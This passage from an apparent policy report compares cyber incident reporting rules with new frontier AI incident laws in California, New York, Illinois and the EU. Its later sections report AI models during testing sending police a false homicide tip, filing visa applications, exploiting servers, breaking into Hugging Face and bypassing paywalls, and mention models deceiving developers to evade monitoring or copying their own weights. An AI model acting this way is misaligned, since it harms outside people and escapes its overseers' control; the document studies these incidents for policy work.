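| Dutch official survey, cited by Meurs and colleagues | Dutch companies with more than 50 employees | 43% of medium and 48% of large companies |

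These figures all cover reports to the police or requests for help, not mandatory reports to a regulator. An operator that can be fined for not reporting may report more often than the victims in the table. It may also report to the police but not to the regulator, or the reverse. US defence contractors are legally required to report, and GAO found that about half of their reports were late, but that finding covers only incidents they eventually reported.

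The table also covers only ransomware. Spies don't publish lists of their victims, so these methods can't measure how often operators report espionage.

### Switzerland's first fifteen months

Since 1 April 2025, operators of Swiss critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) within 24 hours of discovering them. The duty covers energy and water suppliers, transport companies and local governments, among others. The agency has periodically published running totals, and the differences between them give approximate quarterly counts.

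| Period | Mandatory reports (approximate) |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 77 |
| July to September 2025 | 87 |
| October to December 2025 | 58 |
| January to March 2026 | 103 |
| April to June 2026 | 97 |

Fines of up to 100,000 Swiss francs became possible on 1 October 2025, and reports fell by a third in the next three months before rising again. The numbers are small enough that one wave of attacks could easily change them, so the fall doesn't show that fines discourage reporting. The threat of a fine is also fairly remote. The agency can file a criminal complaint only if an operator it suspects of not reporting ignores both an initial contact and a later order, according to the NCSC's *Six-month reporting obligation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructures* (2025).

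The NCSC received 222 mandatory reports in 2025, when the duty applied for only nine months. Its *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026) records 200 in the first half of 2026. The monthly average thus rose by roughly 35 percent, from about 25 reports to 33. Inside IT suggested that the annual total could nearly double if the trend continued, but that compares a full year with nine months.

Many Swiss reports concern incidents that the UK's regulations would not have covered. Unauthorised access to systems made up nearly 26 percent of Swiss reports in the first half of 2026, and most of those cases were email accounts that criminals had taken over through phishing. Ransomware made up about 8 percent. A hijacked email account rarely disrupts an essential service such as water supply, but criminals may use it to attack organisations that trust the sender, so a quick warning can still help.

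The NCSC says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that operators report on time and take the new duty seriously. But it can judge punctuality only from the reports it receives, and it relies on operators to say when they discovered an attack. Its evidence that operators use the system is stronger than its evidence that they report everything they should.

The NCSC's ransomware figures suggest that some incidents go unreported. Its *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026) counted 57 reported ransomware incidents in the second half of 2025. A later publication gave 79 for the same period, apparently because it added cases the agency had observed itself. If so, more than a quarter of the cases the agency knew about did not come from reports. Many of the victims in those cases may have had no duty to report, and the agency says the true number of incidents is probably higher still.

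Switzerland could use capture–recapture to estimate compliance, but the numbers are small. Ransomware accounted for eight percent of 200 reports in half a year, or about 16 cases. If three of those victims were also on leak sites, the estimated total would be twice as high as if six were.

### Have the reports helped anyone?

The Hive operation is the most impressive example here of help for victims. FBI agents took decryption keys from the gang and gave them to hundreds of victims, some in the middle of an attack. According to Kochman, this saved victims from more than $130 million in extortion. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* cites a later FBI estimate that all the keys the bureau has offered since 2022 have helped victims avoid over $800 million in payments. Both figures probably overstate the savings, because some victims would have refused to pay anyway.

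The FBI got the Hive ransomware gang's decryption keys by breaking into the gang's systems, not from victims' reports, so it could help victims who had never contacted it. The operation is therefore weak evidence for a reporting duty, though it is a good argument for infiltrating gangs and a fair reason for victims to call the FBI.

The evidence about warnings is more direct in Switzerland, where the NCSC says its warnings now reach significantly more organisations directly than before the reporting duty began. Operators file reports through its Cyber Security Hub, an online platform that also distributes warnings and technical advice, so the duty gave them a reason to join. About 1,600 organisations were using the platform by the end of 2025.

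That is a benefit, although it comes from registration as much as from the reports. A country could get much of it by requiring operators to join a warning network without making them report incidents. The agency also says the reports help it spot patterns of attack early and warn others, but its annual report gives no example of an attack that such a warning stopped.

To measure the effect of its warnings, an agency would have to follow up with the operators that receive them. Suppose it receives 200 reports, of which 20 contain a usable technical trace. It sends these traces to 1,600 organisations, and on average two of them find each trace in their own logs, which makes 40 discoveries. But if security companies had already sent their customers 15 of the 20 traces, only about ten of those discoveries would be due to the reporting duty. An agency could collect these numbers by asking recipients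 a few questions after each warning.

FireEye's voluntary disclosure of the SolarWinds hack is still the clearest case of one victim's account helping many others. GAO did not look for such cases in its audit of defence contractors' reports.

The UK review looked for wider effects and found that the regulations were "largely working", but this judgement covered the whole law, which also requires operators to secure their systems. In its survey, 51 percent of operators of essential services said they had strengthened existing security policies because of the regulations. Only 16 percent of operators responded, and they may have been the more diligent ones. Most respondents had also been improving their security before the law took effect.

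Of the operators that responded, 45 percent said they had become more likely to voluntarily tell their regulator about incidents below the threshold, while another 45 percent said their attitude had not changed. The review could not determine whether the regulations had reduced the number of incidents, because nobody had collected comparable figures beforehand or knew how many incidents would have happened without the law. It also noted that a fall in reported incidents might only mean that operators were detecting fewer of them.

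The Swiss agency has published counts, GAO audited procedures, and the UK government surveyed operators' opinions. None of this measures whether a reporting duty makes attacks on critical infrastructure rarer or less harmful.

### What breach notification laws can teach

The closest causal evidence comes from American states' breach notification laws. States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

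That result may not carry over to infrastructure. People who learn of a breach can close an account or watch for fraud, and a company that must write to its customers has a strong reason to improve its security to avoid the embarrassment. A confidential report to an authority causes much less embarrassment, and it helps other operators only if the authority issues a warning based on it and they act on that warning. Identity theft is also common enough for researchers to detect a 6 percent change, while attacks that shut down a pipeline are so rare that a much larger improvement could go unnoticed for years.

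EU countries have brought NIS2 into force at different times, and CERT.at has suggested charting each country's reports by the number of months since its own law began. This would show how much a new duty increases reporting. With an independent measure of harm, such as hours of lost hospital or electricity service, researchers could use the same timing to look at whether the duty affects harm too.

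CIRCIA's proposed cut-offs would allow another comparison. A water utility that serves 3,400 people would have to report, while one that serves 3,200 generally would not, and the two are probably alike in most other ways. If utilities just above the cut-off improved their security more than those just below it, the reporting duty would be a likely cause. But CISA would presumably send its warnings to both groups, so the comparison would not measure the benefit Congress wanted most, which is that one operator's report helps protect others.

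## What have frontier AI laws borrowed from cyber incident reporting, and does it fit?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful AI models report serious incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. These laws share several features with the cyber rules. But while a power company reports what an attacker did to it, an AI developer may have to report what its own model did to somebody else.

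### Who reports, and how fast

California's law, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

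Four kinds of event count:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model hacked a company on its own and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

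New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, signed in March 2026, moved some key definitions closer to California's but set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. Its 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

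The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The act sets no deadline in days for these models, but a voluntary code of practice does.

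| Law | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour report |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
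| EU AI Act, under the code of practice | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office |

The EU separately requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report incidents to national authorities. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes both EU duties and says that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. That statement leaves out California, whose law had been in force for four months by then.

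### Similar rules, uncertain origins

Several features of these laws will look familiar to anyone who has read the cyber rules.

| Feature | Cyber example | AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Less time when the danger is greater | Australia's 12 and 72 hours | 24 hours in all three states when lives are in imminent danger |
| First report, then updates | NIS2's early warning, notification and final report | The EU code requires updates and a final report; California makes amendments optional |
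| Confidential reports | CIRCIA's exemption from freedom of information laws | California has a similar exemption |
| Equivalence | CIRCIA's exception for similar federal reports | All three states can accept federal rules instead of their own |
| Limits on using a report against the company | CIRCIA's limits on courts and regulators | None in California's law |

California's equivalence exception is looser than CIRCIA's. CISA can waive a report only if another agency has agreed to share what it receives. California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute even if California never receives a report under it. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard but fails to do so breaks California law. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Illinois must list any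 that qualify on its website, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

None of this proves that the drafters copied cyber law. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature says that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, reflects advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. The report recommends "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report harm from drugs and devices. It argues that such a system can reveal risks regulators did not think to look for, and that companies bear a cost only when something goes wrong.

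Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* compares the Illinois reporting rules to state data breach laws, but this doesn't show what the drafters had in mind. The closest match in wording is between CIRCIA and the Illinois law, which both give 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's original text used the same formula, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The drafters may have taken the deadline from CIRCIA, but the EU also gives 72 hours for reporting personal data breaches.

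### What researchers took from cybersecurity

Researchers have been more open about the reporting systems they draw on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries, including cybersecurity, aviation, nuclear power and health care. Wei and Heim think a phased duty may be appropriate for the most severe AI incidents, with a quick first report that the developer can later amend. An early report would let the government decide whether to respond while the developer investigates.

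Their best evidence from cybersecurity is a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that making companies report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report thefts in which the attackers also took the decryption key. Kesari found that complaints fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. California's exemption for deception during tests could similarly lead developers to leave incidents unreported, because they design their own tests and decide how to describe them.

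Wei and Heim distinguish AI incidents from ordinary cyber incidents. Security means protecting an AI system from outsiders, while safety means preventing the system from harming them. A company can often patch a security flaw, but a model's bad behaviour may appear only sometimes and be hard to remove. They also warn that a reporting system meant for learning works badly if it is also used for punishment, and that few systems do both successfully.

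Many AI proposals draw on aviation instead when the goal is to learn from incidents. Pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use those reports to punish them. The scheme has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer easily to AI, because AI companies compete hard and guard technical details. A railway version of the scheme attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

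They also favour a way to report near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, laws that mainly cover deaths and injuries will miss most of the incidents developers could learn from.

Other proposals borrow more selectively. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, calls for a national reporting hub, but a voluntary one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) names cyber incident reporting as an analogy for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and suggests that agents themselves could be a source of reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) takes cybersecurity and aviation as precedents for its method of recording agents' failures. The registry is meant to add detail about how agents fail that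 general AI incident databases often lack.

### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on unintended actions its models had taken during testing and internal use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used the police department's form to say that it had seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of the killer.

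Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The Philadelphia police said the tip was dated 18 July and had been marked as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

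Other cases were arguably more serious. An Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, but the department processed none of them (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Models also exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data that websites charged for.

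The White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The table is based on the assumptions that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and that the New York and Illinois laws were already in force.

| Rule | Did it cover the false tip? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, because nobody was hurt and the model misled the police, not Anthropic | 13 October |
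| New York | No, for the same reasons | 1 October |
| Illinois | Probably not | 1 October |
| EU code of practice | Probably not, because no serious harm followed | 13 October |

Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October and the White House the next day. On these assumptions, it would have met California's deadline with a few days to spare but missed the 72-hour deadlines by about a week.

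No reporting deadline would have shortened the longer part of the delay, the roughly ten weeks between the tip and its discovery. The deadline in California's law runs only from discovery. A duty to monitor models might have shortened that period. The EU's code of practice includes such a duty, but it covers models after their release, so it might not apply to an internal test.

The laws also missed incidents that look much more like cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That was a fair reading of the law, since nobody died or was injured. The EU code might have required a report within five days, because it counts cyberattacks among serious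 cybersecurity breaches.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have accepted an earlier, stricter bill. OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

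Within hours of Anthropic's report, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The statement would cover the false tip, but it does not set a penalty, name a reporting form or define an incident. A company could not tell whether to report one misdirected form or only a successful break-in.

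CISA has spent years working out such details for cyber incidents, but it has no visible role in the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

### Who must hear about stolen weights?

The theft of model weights is the AI incident that most resembles an ordinary cyber incident, because an intruder breaks in and copies a valuable file. But SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

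Suppose foreign spies copy a developer's best model and use it quietly for a year. The developer discovers the theft within a week but does not have to report it to California, because nobody has been hurt. If criminals later obtain the copy and use it in an attack that kills someone, the developer would have to report within 15 days of discovering this, but by then a warning would be far too late.

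New York's original text would have covered such a theft. According to the National Law Review, it listed the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights, but the event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. The final version adopted California's condition of death or injury, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MS Law Group's summary of the Illinois law mentions unauthorised access to weights without that condition. Illinois followed the other two states in so much else that the summary may have left the condition out.

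The EU code is the clearest. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it expressly counts the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems as such breaches.

Cyber rules may cover the theft of an AI model's weights better than the American AI laws do. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a large AI company would probably count as part of the information technology sector, and the theft would be a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the company would have to report it to CISA within 72 hours. In the EU, a developer that also counts as a cloud company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, because the rules for digital businesses treat the theft of trade secrets as significant. A developer listed on an American stock exchange would have to inform investors if the theft was material.

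Until CIRCIA takes effect, an American AI developer that is not publicly traded and has no relevant government contract may not have to report the theft of a model to anyone. This is the easiest gap to close, because a developer can know that a model has been stolen without judging how dangerous it is.

Misuse of a model without theft is another gap. In 2026 a few contractors used a flaw to gain access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had access for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. They took no weights, so even a rule that covered every theft would not cover the incident. New York's original list included "unauthorized use of a frontier model".

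### Where the comparison fails

CISA expected its proposed rule to cover more than 316,000 organisations, whereas very few companies can train a model large enough to fall under SB 53. This weakens the usual argument against a low reporting threshold, that it creates too much work for companies and the government. If ten developers each sent 100 reports a year, and each report took the three hours that CISA assumed for its own form, the developers would spend 3,000 hours in total, less than two people's work for a year. One small office could read all 1,000 reports.

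The threshold would still need a lower limit, because developers who look can find a very large number of minor events. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of what its models had done to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Reports are also hard to keep anonymous when there are so few frontier AI companies. CISA can describe an attack on "a water utility" without revealing which of thousands it was. But if California's summary mentions a model that hacked another company during a test, most readers who follow AI will know whose model it was.

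A more basic difference is that the developer may have caused the harm it is reporting. CIRCIA protects reports partly because the reporting company is a victim that needs encouragement to come forward. A developer whose model breaks into somebody else's servers is closer to a factory reporting a chemical leak, so full protection from enforcement would be harder to justify. The people who most need help are also outside the company, and SB 53 does not require the developer to tell them, although the White House now expects companies to.

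California gives developers confidentiality but little legal protection. Its emergency office receives the reports, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for a single failure to report is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no penalty under that provision. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives the reports directly. By Wei and Heim's reasoning, this arrangement favours accountability over learning and may make developers more cautious about what they write.

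Outsiders are also less likely to catch an AI developer that doesn't report an incident than a ransomware victim that doesn't. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for more than two months. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), so the police had no obvious way to connect the tip with Anthropic, whose own records contained the evidence.

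SB 53 partly makes up for this by forbidding developers from punishing staff who handle incident risks for telling the authorities about a violation or a serious danger to the public. The public can also report incidents, but the emergency office is only required to review reports from developers.

Sometimes a developer cannot see what happened in an incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of one agent passing harmful code or instructions to another. The company running the first agent would not observe what the second one did. A customer or website owner might, but the American laws require only developers to report.

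Despite these differences, the best argument for cyber reporting, that a warning from one operator can help others find problems they have missed, also applies to AI. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, which it had previously missed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

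But Anthropic learned of the problem from a public statement. A confidential report to California might not have reached it. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention other developers. CISA, by contrast, would have to share useful details from CIRCIA reports with others at risk. California could easily add a similar duty, since there are few developers to warn.

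A useful warning would also need more detail than California requires. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four things, according to IRMI. Another AI developer would need to know which tools the model could use, how much freedom it had and which safeguard failed, while a server address would rarely help. The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) covers much of this, including the model's version, its level of autonomy and its connections to other software.

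### Waiting for the first figures

California had published no official count of SB 53 reports by early December 2026. The law requires the emergency office to produce an annual report, starting on 1 January 2027, with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's annual reports start in 2028.

California's first count could be very low or even zero, because the state has already decided that one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 did not qualify. As with the UK's thirteen reports in 2019, a low number would be hard to interpret. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The office could help by also publishing the number of reports that fell below the threshold and the kinds of incident they described.
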